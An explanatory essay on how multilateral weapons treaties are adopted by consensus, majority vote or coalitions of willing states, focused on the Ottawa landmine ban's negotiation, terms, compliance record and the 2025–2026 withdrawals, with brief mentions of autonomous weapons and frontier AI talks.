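# Weapons Treaties Made by Majority Vote or by Coalitions of Willing States, and What They Suggest for AI Agreements

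## How weapons treaties are negotiated and adopted

A weapons treaty is a written agreement in which states accept legal limits on using, making, storing or selling a kind of weapon. No world legislature can impose such limits, so they apply only where governments agree to them. Multilateral disarmament talks have traditionally worked by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Consensus gives the major military powers, usually including the United States, Russia and China, a reason to take part, since nobody can outvote them. It also allows any one state to block the talks.

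Since the mid-1990s, states that wanted a treaty have got around that obstacle several times. They banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives) in 2008 through their own talks. They used votes in the United Nations General Assembly to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 and to open the talks that produced a ban on nuclear weapons in 2017. Governments that want rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, now face a similar choice because a conference in Geneva failed to open treaty negotiations in November 2026. A group of mostly middle powers has also begun to act on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) without the United States and China.

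### From mandate to withdrawal

A negotiation starts with a mandate, in which states set the subject and the kind of result they want. The General Assembly resolution behind the nuclear weapons ban convened a conference "to negotiate a legally binding instrument to prohibit nuclear weapons" (quoted in Human Rights Watch, *An Agenda for Action*, 2022). Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, gave their expert group on autonomous weapons a looser mandate. The group was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025), which either a treaty or a political declaration would satisfy.

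Participants then agree on rules of procedure, which settle who may speak, who may propose text and how the meeting takes decisions. The default rule for adopting a treaty text comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make treaties. Under Article 9, adoption normally requires the consent of every state that helped to draw up the text. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. UN practice treats a state that abstains as not voting, so if 120 states attend and 20 abstain, 67 votes are enough to adopt the text. States that want a treaty conference to work by consensus therefore have to write it into the rules or persuade the others to act as if it were there.

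Delegates negotiate the text article by article and then adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. A government that supports the text can then sign it. If the treaty also requires ratification, signing creates only a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which is not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless the state has made clear that it will not join. The state accepts the treaty's obligations when it ratifies, which it does by depositing a formal document, usually after its parliament has approved. A state that never signed can accept the same obligations through accession. Some treaties let a joining state attach a reservation that exempts it from particular provisions, but the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons all prohibit reservations.

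A treaty starts to bind the states that have ratified it, known from then on as states parties, when it enters into force. The negotiators set the condition for this, usually a number of ratifications. The landmine treaty needed 40 (Naidoo and McMillin, *Towards Ottawa*, 1997) and entered into force in March 1999, about eighteen months after adoption. If a treaty has no such clause, under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention it enters into force only when all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. A low threshold lets willing states start without the others, but if the treaty requires ratification by particular states, each of them can block its entry into force, whatever voting rule the conference used.

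States can also withdraw from a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent, under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it requires at least twelve months' notice. The treaty continues for the remaining parties, even if their number falls below the number needed for it to enter into force.

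### What a treaty can do to states that stay out

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. A state that has not joined the landmine treaty can therefore keep making and laying mines without breaching it, however many other states have ratified it.

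Customary international law is the main exception, and Article 38 leaves room for it. A customary rule arises when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as a legal duty. Such a rule binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A treaty can help create one if states outside it start to act as its parties do and to describe that conduct as legally required. The law of treaties is itself an example of customary law. LegaCarta, a treaty database, describes the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* as a codification of binding customary law, and the United States, which never ratified the convention, accepts many of its rules as customary law.

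A state can exempt itself from a customary rule by objecting openly and consistently while the rule is forming and maintaining the objection afterwards. International lawyers call such a state a persistent objector. The exemption fails only against peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the prohibition of genocide, from which international law permits no departure. It seriously limits what weapons treaties can achieve through custom. The states with large stocks of a weapon have the strongest motive to object, and their foreign ministries know how to put an objection on record, so custom tends to be weakest against the governments whose conduct matters most.

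Supporters of these treaties therefore put much of their hope in stigma rather than law. Stigma is a loss of legitimacy that discourages the use, production or financing of a weapon, even by those the treaty does not bind. A general may avoid a weapon that allies have outlawed, and a bank may stop lending to its manufacturer. Whether stigma has these effects is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between weapons.

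### Three forums and their voting rules

Consensus is a weaker condition than unanimity. In *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the UN's disarmament office, explain that consensus exists when no state formally objects, for instance by asking for a vote. A single formal objection therefore blocks a decision, but a state that dislikes much of a text can let it pass and put its complaints on record.

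The Conference on Disarmament, in Geneva, has 65 members, including all nine nuclear-armed states. Rule 18 of its rules of procedure (2022) requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". This applies to procedure as well as substance. Members must agree each year on an agenda and a programme of work, so one objection can prevent a negotiation from starting. Amending the rules, including rule 18, also requires consensus. Other states have reserved seats at plenary meetings and may submit papers, but they have no part in the decisions. In 1997 Naidoo and McMillin pointed out that Angola and Mozambique, two of the most heavily mined countries in the world, did not belong to the Conference, which some governments wanted to put in charge of landmines. Neither was on the membership list in 2022.

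Any state may join the CCW, and 126 had done so by late 2022. Members attach protocols to the convention, each covering one type of weapon or hazard, such as blinding lasers. They also decide by consensus, though the legal basis for this is weaker. Rule 34 in the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only refers back to Article 8 of the convention, under which members adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself. *Majorities, Not Consensus* (Rosert, 2021) explains that delegates adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The consensus rule otherwise rests on practice. In the CCW Second Review Conference's *Final Document* (2001), the president affirmed that members had proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote.

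Rosert therefore proposes that CCW members keep consensus as the aim but fall back on a two-thirds vote. She cites the UN's lawyers, who advised in 1995 that a CCW conference was free to choose another voting procedure. The legal argument is good, but a state that values its veto would fight the first vote hardest, and the lawyers' opinion allows members to vote but does not oblige them to. The argument is also weaker for the expert group on autonomous weapons, because its CCW mandate explicitly requires it to work and report by consensus.

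The General Assembly gives each of the UN's 193 members one vote. Disarmament proposals go first to its First Committee, which decides by simple majority, and then to the full Assembly, where the UN Charter requires two-thirds for important questions and a simple majority for the rest. Votes are routine in the First Committee. Ebo and Prizeman count 63 proposals that it adopted at the session that opened in September 2025, and its members voted on 49 of them. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are recommendations, so it cannot legislate a ban, but it can call a negotiating conference, adopt a finished treaty text and open it for signature.

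The treaty banning nuclear test explosions passed through two of these forums in 1996. The Conference on Disarmament had negotiated a text, but India refused to accept it, which under rule 18 blocked its adoption there. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, where India could not block it alone. The Assembly adopted it by vote, with India voting against, as Ebo and Prizeman recount. If the text had been a draft protocol to the CCW, India could have blocked it there too. But the Assembly's vote only settled the wording. The treaty enters into force only when 44 named states, including India, have ratified it, and three decades later it is still not in force.

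### Two ways round a block

When some states block a treaty in a forum that decides by consensus, others can set up a free-standing process, in which willing governments negotiate outside any standing UN negotiating body and set their own rules. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions were negotiated this way. States can also take the General Assembly route, using a vote there to open negotiations, as they did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, or to adopt a text already negotiated elsewhere, as they did for the nuclear test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty.

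The routes differ first in who takes part. The conveners of a free-standing process can require a commitment from states before admitting them. According to Human Rights Watch, the first landmine meeting, in Ottawa in October 1996, admitted as participants only states that had endorsed a draft declaration calling for urgent talks on a ban. To take full part in the final negotiations, a state had to sign a second declaration, and governments that would not sign could attend as observers. Naidoo and McMillin quote one slogan for the process, "open to all, but hostage to no-one". When the General Assembly convenes a conference, every UN member may attend without making such a commitment, so opponents must decide whether to stay away or to come and argue. The nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 negotiations on a nuclear weapons ban, while the Netherlands took part and then cast the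 only vote against the treaty.

In a free-standing process, the host sets the rules together with the core group, the small set of governments that plans and steers the talks. Norway, which hosted the final landmine conference, circulated draft rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus proved impossible. It modeled them on the rules of the conference that drafted the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions, the basic treaties on protecting war victims. The core group for cluster munitions also wrote the treaty drafts. It avoided the UN habit of printing every rival wording in brackets, which tends to keep the weakest options under consideration until the last day. Neither conference voted on its treaty. Human Rights Watch argues that the possibility of a vote made delegates readier to compromise, which is plausible, since a state that cannot block a text gains little by holding out.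 But the entry pledges had already kept out most states that might have wanted to block a treaty, and nobody can separate the two effects from these cases alone.

When states negotiate a treaty through the General Assembly, the Assembly's rules, which permit voting, apply unless states choose otherwise. A conference's mandate or rules can still require consensus, which gives every state a veto. The Assembly convened the conference that drafted the Arms Trade Treaty, but the conference worked by consensus, and when three states objected, supporters had to go back to the Assembly for a vote.

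Funding also depends on who convenes the talks. When the General Assembly convenes a conference, the UN's regular budget normally pays for the rooms, interpreters and documents. All UN members pay assessed contributions to that budget, including those that voted against the talks. CCW members share the cost of their review conferences on a similar scale. A free-standing process depends on its hosts and sympathetic donors for money. In the cluster munition talks, Norway also paid for delegates from poorer countries to attend, through a sponsorship programme that the UN Development Programme helped to run. A coalition with no wealthy member would struggle to fund such sponsorship, and many of the affected states whose participation gives the process its authority would not attend.

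Campaign groups can participate most fully in a free-standing process. Human Rights Watch reports that they had almost the same standing as states during the cluster munition talks. They spoke in plenary and working sessions and circulated legal analyses, but could not formally propose treaty language or take part in adoption. At the nuclear weapons talks in New York, they could address open sessions, but delegates excluded them from the closed meetings that finished the text, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in the laws of war. Consensus forums give campaign groups less access. The Conference on Disarmament keeps their letters on file and circulates a list of them. CCW rules let the groups attend public meetings and speak by invitation, with the meeting's approval, but states can challenge even that access. In November 2024, Russia would confirm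 the rules of procedure only if members restricted observers, and the annual meeting had to go ahead informally, as Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

Both routes can produce a stricter treaty more quickly, but the states that own the weapons may not take part. According to Human Rights Watch, the landmine, cluster munition and nuclear weapons treaties each took between seven and fifteen months from launch to adoption. Human Rights Watch campaigned for the first two, and its count leaves out the years of discussion before each launch, but the pace is still far quicker than anything the Conference on Disarmament has managed this century. It also regards the absence of the major powers as partly an advantage, because negotiators could concentrate on what the majority wanted.

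In 1997, by contrast, the United States objected that a landmine treaty without China, Russia and India could not be universal. It preferred to pursue a ban in the Conference on Disarmament, where China and Russia had seats. Rosert, who wants majority voting within the CCW rather than a departure from it, argues that governments tend to shift their positions a little when they hear the case against a weapon year after year, and that this pressure gradually fades once the supporters of a ban meet by themselves.

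How much a state's absence from a treaty matters probably depends on what the treaty is meant to do. Ebo and Prizeman suggest that flexible voting could win broad support for some rules on the conduct of war, but that measures on the possession of nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that have them. A state without cluster munitions can still promise never to acquire them, refuse to let an ally store them on its soil and help clear those already in the ground, but a state without nuclear weapons cannot dismantle another country's warheads.

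## The Ottawa process and the landmine ban of 1997

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it, and many kinds stay live for years after the soldiers who laid them have left. In the mid-1990s, landmines killed or maimed more than 25,000 people a year, according to US President Clinton's *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters* (1997). The only treaty rules on these mines were in a CCW protocol that members spent 1995 and early 1996 revising.

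They adopted the new version by consensus on 3 May 1996. It extended the rules to civil wars, prohibited mines that detectors cannot find and confined long-lived mines to marked areas. *Walking Together or Divided Agenda* (Brem and Rutherford, 2001) points out that it also let states delay the rule on undetectable mines for nine years. According to Wurst's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, it barely restricted "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. It defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, so a government could keep a mine by claiming it had some other main purpose. Britain had already relabelled one model "a runway denial mine".

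A committee of the U.S. Congress later commended the protocol for having "little or no impact" on American forces while promising fewer civilian casualties and wide ratification. Supporters of a ban thought that a rule with so little effect on a major army would not change much on the ground. Maslen and Herby, who both served on the Red Cross delegation in the later talks, report in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (1998) that more than 40 states already wanted a total ban. Because decisions required consensus, that number was not enough to get one.

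### From Ottawa to Brussels

As the Geneva conference closed, Canada announced that it would invite pro-ban states to a strategy meeting. Fifty governments participated fully in the meeting, held in Ottawa from 3 to 5 October 1996, and 24 more observed. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a ban. He had not warned the delegates, and some thought the idea "foolhardy" (Rutherford 1999, *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*). Jody Williams, who coordinated the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, recalled in a speech that she and her colleagues bet over dinner on how many states would sign, and that the highest guess was 75 (Disarmament Diplomacy 1997, *Ottawa Landmines Convention*).

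The deadline forced a choice on governments that had been able to favour a ban without saying when it should take effect. The United States, for example, had called in 1994 for the "eventual elimination" of landmines. Rutherford also credits the deadline with helping Italian campaigners persuade Italy, then a leading producer, to join when it might otherwise have kept deliberating.

Austria supplied a draft within weeks that banned the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of anti-personnel mines, and states then argued over changes to that text. The core group that formed around it was Austria, Belgium, Canada, Ireland, Mexico, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland. *Adoption of the Convention*, an official chronology of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, reports that the General Assembly passed resolution 51/45S in December by 155 votes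 to none, with 10 abstentions. The resolution urged states to "pursue vigorously" a ban treaty. The vote showed how few governments would oppose a ban in public, but it did not commit them to Axworthy's timetable. The United States had introduced the resolution, but five weeks later it chose a different forum for negotiating a ban.

Delegates from 111 governments discussed the Austrian draft in Vienna in February 1997. The Red Cross and the campaign pressed them to remove the word "primarily" from the definition, which Austria had copied from the 1996 protocol. The delegates were about evenly divided, but more of the active states came to support the removal in the following weeks, and Austria dropped the word from its second draft in March. To reassure states that wanted to keep anti-tank mines, Austria also exempted those fitted with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone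 tampers with it.

In April, 121 countries met in Bonn to discuss verification. Germany wanted stronger checks than states' own reports. Mexico was opposed, partly because it regarded the treaty as humanitarian law, which traditionally has no inspectors, and partly because it thought inspection impractical. Austria then dropped the terms "verification" and "on-site challenge inspection" from its third draft but kept a milder procedure for fact-finding missions. Rutherford explains the choice as a way to attract more signatories and so offset the major powers' opposition. Weaker checks were tolerable because a few hundred hidden mines would not threaten another state's survival, whereas a few hidden nuclear warheads might.

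More than 150 states attended the last preparatory talks, in Brussels in June, and 97 signed a declaration. The declaration endorsed a comprehensive ban, sent the Austrian text to a final conference in Oslo and repeated the aim of signing a treaty in Ottawa by the end of the year.

### The argument for Geneva

The Clinton administration announced on 17 January 1997 that it would seek a landmine ban through the Conference on Disarmament. Russia and China, the leading producers, had already said that they would not join the Ottawa process. Walkling's *U.S. Favors CD Negotiations To Achieve Ban on Landmines* quotes Robert Bell, an official of the US National Security Council, who wanted a ban that "really touches the countries that are causing the problem". Australia, Britain, France, Germany and Italy also favoured the Conference at that point. France's ambassador said that it was better to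 wait for a good treaty than to rush into a useless one.

In July, Ralph Earle of the US arms control agency supported the argument with figures. More than half of the Conference's members had not associated themselves with the Brussels Declaration, and he estimated that they accounted for half or more of the world's population, economic output and past mine activity. He argued that exporters were far more likely to accept an agreement they had helped negotiate. Russia's UN ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, had already told the First Committee that a treaty drafted without the major producers would be "senseless".

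Patrick Leahy, the leading advocate of a ban in the US Senate, replied that consensus "rewards holdout states, who effectively have a veto". Wurst adds, as a precedent, that China and France joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty more than two decades after it opened for signature, though neither had helped to draft it. The Red Cross similarly said in Vienna that no major treaty of humanitarian law had attracted every state at the start, and that two major powers had voted in 1899 against the ban on expanding bullets that most states later observed.

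By June 1997 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva had agreed only to appoint an Australian diplomat, John Campbell, to consult on a possible mandate, and Syria's delegate had to leave the room for even that to pass. In August Campbell said that landmines would not reach the agenda until the outcome of the Ottawa process was clear.

Some supporters of a ban had helped to obstruct the forum, however, so this was not a fair test of it. Mexico, a member of the core group, led the open opposition to a landmine mandate. It wanted nuclear disarmament to come first, and it feared that talks on mines in Geneva would take longer. The Acronym Institute reported at the time that Russia and China said little, though they wanted to keep the option of using mines. Canada spoke in favour of taking up mines in the Conference but named no date. People close to the Canadian government told Velin (1997, *Stage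 Three Of The Ottawa Process*) that Canada wanted deadlock, at least until its own treaty was ready.

Better evidence comes from 1998, when the Ottawa text was already finished and the United States asked the Conference only for a ban on transfers. Human Rights Watch's *Americas*, a survey of national landmine policies, records that this attempt failed too. Campaigners opposed this effort as well, because they feared that a partial measure would weaken the full ban. But if the Conference could not begin talks even on a transfer ban, the mildest version of the proposal, it was unlikely to have produced a full ban. The American argument was right about which states mattered most, but it gave no reason to think that they would agree to a ban in Geneva.

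### The rules at Oslo

The Oslo conference opened on 1 September 1997 with 90 states as full participants and 32 as observers. The Brussels Declaration served as the entry pledge. According to Brem and Rutherford, Axworthy's adviser John English called this "self-selection" and said it was meant to keep opponents from sabotaging the talks. The screening was imperfect, since the United States entered as a full participant while still seeking exceptions to the ban.

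Delegates started from a complete draft, so a state that wanted an exception needed a two-thirds majority to add it. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments but voted on none. The conference president, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, and the colleagues who chaired smaller groups judged which position had the majority and moved on. Rutherford argues that the possibility of a vote deterred states from proposing changes to the core of the ban unless they could count on support from many others. Selebi concluded the negotiations within the three weeks allotted.

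Campaigners were unusually involved in the negotiations. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which six aid and human rights groups had built into a coalition of more than 1,000, was an official observer at the conference. It had written a model treaty early in 1997, and Austria used several elements of it in its own draft. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) also put a campaigner on their national delegation, so some campaigners negotiated for states. The Red Cross, also an observer, had better access to military circles and proposed workable wording, including the system of extensions for countries too heavily mined to meet a clearance deadline. Unlike the Red Cross, which had to stay neutral, the campaign could criticise governments by name.

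Outside events also helped. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against landmines, died the day before the conference opened, and the press followed the talks closely. The terms that the United States presented were a direct test of the voting rule.

### The American terms

Washington had only observed the earlier meetings. On 18 August it announced that it would negotiate in Oslo, and it brought a list of changes that Rutherford describes as a take-it-or-leave-it package of five connected parts:

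- an exception for mines in Korea, which the delegation worded to cover states serving in a UN command where an armistice was in force;
- a new definition that would allow "mixed" systems, which scatter anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them;
- a delay, either by holding back entry into force until most producers and users had ratified or by letting a state defer parts of the treaty for nine years;
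- stronger verification;
- a right to withdraw in a national emergency.

The Institute for Policy Studies gives a slightly different list, with a right to make reservations in place of verification.

Clinton defended the two demands that mattered most to him. The first was to keep mines in Korea, where he said 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced an army of a million only 27 miles from Seoul. He argued that mines in a marked zone without villages would slow an attack until reinforcements came. The second was to exempt American anti-tank systems, because he thought it unfair that the treaty banned them but allowed other countries' systems. Other countries attached an anti-handling device to the anti-tank mine, while the United States scattered separate anti-personnel mines around it. American negotiators proposed to count anything placed "near" an anti-tank mine as an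 anti-handling device. One delegate told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow", and delegates asked the Americans how near "near" was.

The military case for the mines was also disputed within the United States. In 1996, 15 retired senior officers, including former commanders of US forces in Korea, wrote that anti-personnel mines were "not essential" and that a ban would not endanger American troops. Campaigners argued in a report based on US Army records that the mines had seriously endangered American soldiers in Korea and Vietnam.

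Some governments were willing to compromise. Australia, Germany and Spain supported parts of the package, and Japan wanted a grace period. The African states insisted in Oslo on an immediate ban without exceptions. In May, 42 of them had met in South Africa and unanimously called for a ban across the continent. Velin considered them numerous enough to deny the United States a two-thirds majority, which is nearly right. If all 90 participants had voted, an amendment would have needed 60 votes, so 31 opponents could have blocked it. Velin's list of participants includes 26 African states, so they would have needed five more votes, and the core group alone had nine members outside Africa.

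The Americans gave up the Korean exception and asked instead for a nine-year deferral that would have let them keep their mines there. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton about dropping every American demand except a long deferral, and campaigners denounced the idea. The ICRC's *Oslo Diplomatic Conference on an international total ban on anti-personnel landmines* records that on 16 September the conference gave the United States 24 hours to consult further. The next day the head of the American delegation, Eric Newsom, said he had not found enough support, and the United States withdrew without forcing a vote it expected to lose. Delegates agreed on the text that day and formally adopted it on 18 September. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* quotes Axworthy as saying that the pro-ban states "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

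### What an American signature would have been worth

The United States held about 14 million anti-personnel mines, one of the largest arsenals outside Russia and China. A treaty on the terms Washington wanted would have covered much less than the full arsenal. The United States had already stopped exports and planned to destroy some three million long-lived mines by 1999. It wanted to keep another million for Korea, at least for a time, and to keep the mixed systems indefinitely. In its first years, such a treaty would mostly have made existing US policy legally binding.

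Signing the treaty would not have bound the United States to ratify it. Ratification required the Senate's consent, and Human Rights Watch noted in 1999 that the United States had not yet ratified even the 1996 protocol, which its own negotiators had promoted. Delegates in Oslo also doubted that American membership would bring in other countries. They thought China and Russia would not sign any clear ban in the near future, however much the conference weakened the text to satisfy Washington.

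The most likely gains from US membership were political and financial. The United States spent more than any other country on clearing mines, and as a member it would have had a stake in the treaty's success. NATO allies would also have avoided the awkward question of whether they could let American forces store mines on their soil or carry them across it. But the money did not depend on signing. On the day he rejected the treaty, Clinton proposed to increase US spending on mine clearance by about a quarter.

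The concessions would have weakened the treaty because other states could have used them too. Venezuela had asked for a right to lay mines when its territory was seriously threatened, and Kuwait and Turkey also said that the text neglected their security. A right to withdraw in an emergency would have released governments from the ban in wartime, when they were most likely to want mines. The Spokesman-Review calculated that a nine-year deferral, added to the treaty's ten years for clearing mined land, could have given a state up to 19 years to finish clearing. Leahy thought that exceptions would also weaken the stigma against mines, because a treaty that works by stigmatizing a weapon "cannot have different standards for different nations".

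These objections are stronger against the exemption for mixed systems, which had no end date and would have blurred the definition for everyone, than against a deferral, which would have expired. Delegates did consider a general transition period, and The Independent reported that they had discussed two years, while the United States wanted nine. Nine years from 1997 was 2006, the date by which Clinton then ordered the Pentagon to have alternatives ready for Korea. In May 1998 his administration promised to sign by 2006 if it had also found suitable replacements for its mixed systems, but the United States never signed. A deferral without the other exceptions might therefore have turned a conditional promise into a legal deadline. It is far from certain that Washington would have accepted this, because Clinton insisted on keeping the anti-tank systems as well as on having more time.

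The refusal did not deter the wavering governments. In September Velin had listed Australia, Greece, Japan, Spain and Venezuela as undecided or unlikely to sign, and all five signed in December. Japan's foreign minister, Keizo Obuchi, had said after Oslo that his country could hardly pay to clear mines in Cambodia and reject the treaty. The coalition therefore lost one signature of uncertain value by holding to the text and, as far as the record shows, hardly any others.

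### What the treaty requires

A state party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The table compares the main terms with those of the first Austrian draft, following Maslen and Herby's account.

| Subject | First Austrian draft, 1996 | Treaty adopted in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Mines covered | Those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person | Those "designed" to be exploded by a person |
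| Destroying stockpiles | Within 1 year, with a possible 1-year deferral | Within 4 years |
| Clearing mined land | Within 5 years, with a possible 2 more | Within 10 years, with renewable extensions of up to 10 |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice, if extraordinary events threaten supreme interests | 6 months' notice, but without effect while the state is in an armed conflict |

The prohibitions hardly changed during the talks, except that the definition became stricter. The negotiators compromised on deadlines instead, mainly for states that had large stocks to destroy or too many mines in the ground to clear in five years. Each state's deadlines run from the date the treaty enters into force for it. To extend its clearance deadline, a state must explain what it has done so far and why it needs longer, and a majority of the parties voting must approve.

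Parties may keep some mines to train deminers and test equipment. Delegates could not agree on a figure, so the text allows only "the minimum number absolutely necessary". Several states understood this to mean one or two thousand. But Austria soon announced that it would keep 58 mines and Italy 10,000, according to *The Ottawa Process and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty* (1998).

Parties able to do so must help others clear mines, destroy stocks and care for survivors. None of Austria's three drafts had included care for survivors, and the campaign and the Red Cross persuaded governments in Oslo to add it. Each party must also pass any laws needed to punish violations on its territory.

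On compliance, the negotiators compromised between the German and Mexican positions. Each party must report its stockpiles, mined areas and progress to the UN within 180 days and then every year. A party that suspects another of a violation can request an explanation, which is due within 28 days, and can raise an unsatisfactory answer at a meeting of the parties. A majority at that meeting can send a fact-finding mission on 72 hours' notice, and the state concerned must let it in. The parties can then recommend remedies, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, but the treaty provides no penalties.

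The withdrawal clause was another compromise. Some states wanted no right to leave at all because they feared that governments would use it once a war had begun. The final wording stops a state from escaping the ban during a war, but a government that expects a war can still leave before it starts, as several European states did in 2025 and 2026.

A total of 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, and Canada, Ireland and Mauritius also ratified it there. Negotiators had argued over how many ratifications the treaty should need to enter into force. The Red Cross pointed out that the Geneva Conventions had needed only two, while some governments wanted more than 40 because they were giving up a weapon that their neighbours might keep. The negotiators kept Austria's original figure of 40. The fortieth state ratified in September 1998, and the treaty entered into force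 on 1 March 1999.

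## The landmine ban in force and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The first states parties had until March 2003 to destroy their stockpiles, and most met the deadline. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines has tracked compliance since 1999 in its yearly Landmine Monitor, whose 2026 edition appeared on 24 November. By then 94 countries had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The treaty's secretariat gives a slightly lower total of over 53 million in a press release (Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, 2026).

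The treaty probably deserves more credit for the destruction of 55 million stockpiled mines than for any other change in landmines since 1997. Armies rarely destroy serviceable weapons just because a war has ended, and the treaty set a deadline. Many of the mines were old and would have been scrapped eventually, so the treaty's real effect is smaller than the total. But Finland evidently gave up mines it valued. It joined in 2012 despite doubts in its armed forces, destroyed about a million mines by the end of 2015, and in October 2026 was planning to acquire a million new ones.

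### Cleared land and casualties

Thirty-two parties have cleared every known minefield on their territory, most recently Croatia in March 2026. Global Rift reports that 99 states had mined land in 1999 and 57 in 2024. The decline may since have reversed. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), a summary by the British demining charity MAG, counts at least 65 states and other areas with suspected or confirmed contamination and reports that the amount of land cleared or released as safe fell in 2025.

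The treaty's effect on mine clearance is harder to isolate. It gave mined countries a deadline and donors a list of countries to help, but demining also needs money and an end to the fighting. Nepal never joined, yet it cleared its last minefield in 2011, five years after its civil war ended. Demining programmes shrank or closed in 2025 after budget cuts by the United States and other governments, as The Nation's *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* reported. The United States had long been the largest donor, though it never joined the treaty. Contributions to the UN's trust fund for mine action had already been falling, and dropped from $125 million to $46 million in the seven years to 2025, according to a UN release carried by YubaNet (2026). The treaty requires its parties to help but lets each decide what it can afford.

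Casualties have risen for three years in a row. The figures below are Landmine Monitor's totals as first published.

| Year | People killed or injured by mines and explosive remnants of war |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7,073 |
| 2021 | 5,544 |
| 2022 | 4,710 |
| 2023 | 5,757 |
| 2024 | 6,279 |
| 2025 | 6,929 |

Of the 2025 victims, 1,955 died and 4,930 survived with injuries, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). The researchers could not establish what happened to the other 44. About 84% of the victims were civilians. Casualties were lowest in 2013, at roughly 3,500. Common Dreams reports 165,724 recorded casualties between 1999 and 2024, or about 6,400 a year, so 2025 was somewhat worse than the average year since the treaty took effect.

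These numbers are a poor measure of the ban. They include people hurt by unexploded shells and bombs, which the treaty does not cover. MAG's *2025 Landmine Monitor out now* (2025) attributes 1,540 of the 2024 casualties to factory-made anti-personnel mines and 2,077 to improvised mines. The treaty prohibits both kinds, but armed groups, which make most of the improvised ones, cannot join it. The totals also depend on how well researchers can count casualties in a war zone. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) listed 745 casualties in Myanmar for the previous year, and five months later the final figure was 1,891. Because today's totals include only recorded casualties, they are not comparable with the 25,000 victims a year that President Clinton cited in 1997, which was an estimate of all casualties.

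The casualty figures mainly reflect wars. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 casualties. In Syria the number rose by more than 50% because people were returning to mined land after the fall of the Assad government. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) attributes part of the year's toll to new use, production and acquisition of mines. New use certainly added to the toll in Myanmar. The European withdrawals cannot have added to it, because the first took effect on 27 December 2025.

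### Who still lays mines

Use by governments is a better test, because the treaty directly forbids it. In the treaty's first two decades, researchers confirmed only one case of a party's forces laying mines, in Yemen in 2011. Use also became uncommon among the government forces of countries that had not joined. In some years of the late 2010s, Myanmar's army was the only army that Landmine Monitor found laying new mines.

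That changed with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report on the latest edition, lists five governments whose forces recently used anti-personnel mines: Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran. Of these, only Ukraine is a party to the treaty. Armed groups laid mines in a dozen more countries, from Colombia to Togo. There was also evidence of new mines on the border between Thailand and Cambodia, both parties to the treaty, though the researchers could not confirm who had laid them.

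Supporters of the treaty have long claimed that the stigma it attaches to mines also changes the behaviour of countries that have not joined. At a meeting of the parties in June 2026, a Norwegian aid group described this stigma as "reaching far beyond States Parties alone" (NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026)). The record on production and trade partly supports the claim. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines and around 40 have stopped, and open sales between governments had almost ceased by the late 1990s. But several of these changes came before the treaty. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992 and Russia announced a partial moratorium in 1994, so the treaty reinforced a change already under way.

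The claim is weaker for the use of mines in war. India and Pakistan, which had large stocks and had not joined the ban, mined long stretches of their border during the crisis of 2001 and 2002, a few years after the ban, when its prestige was high. Russia laid mines in Chechnya in the same period. The countries outside the ban that did not use mines were mostly those with no border to defend against an invasion.

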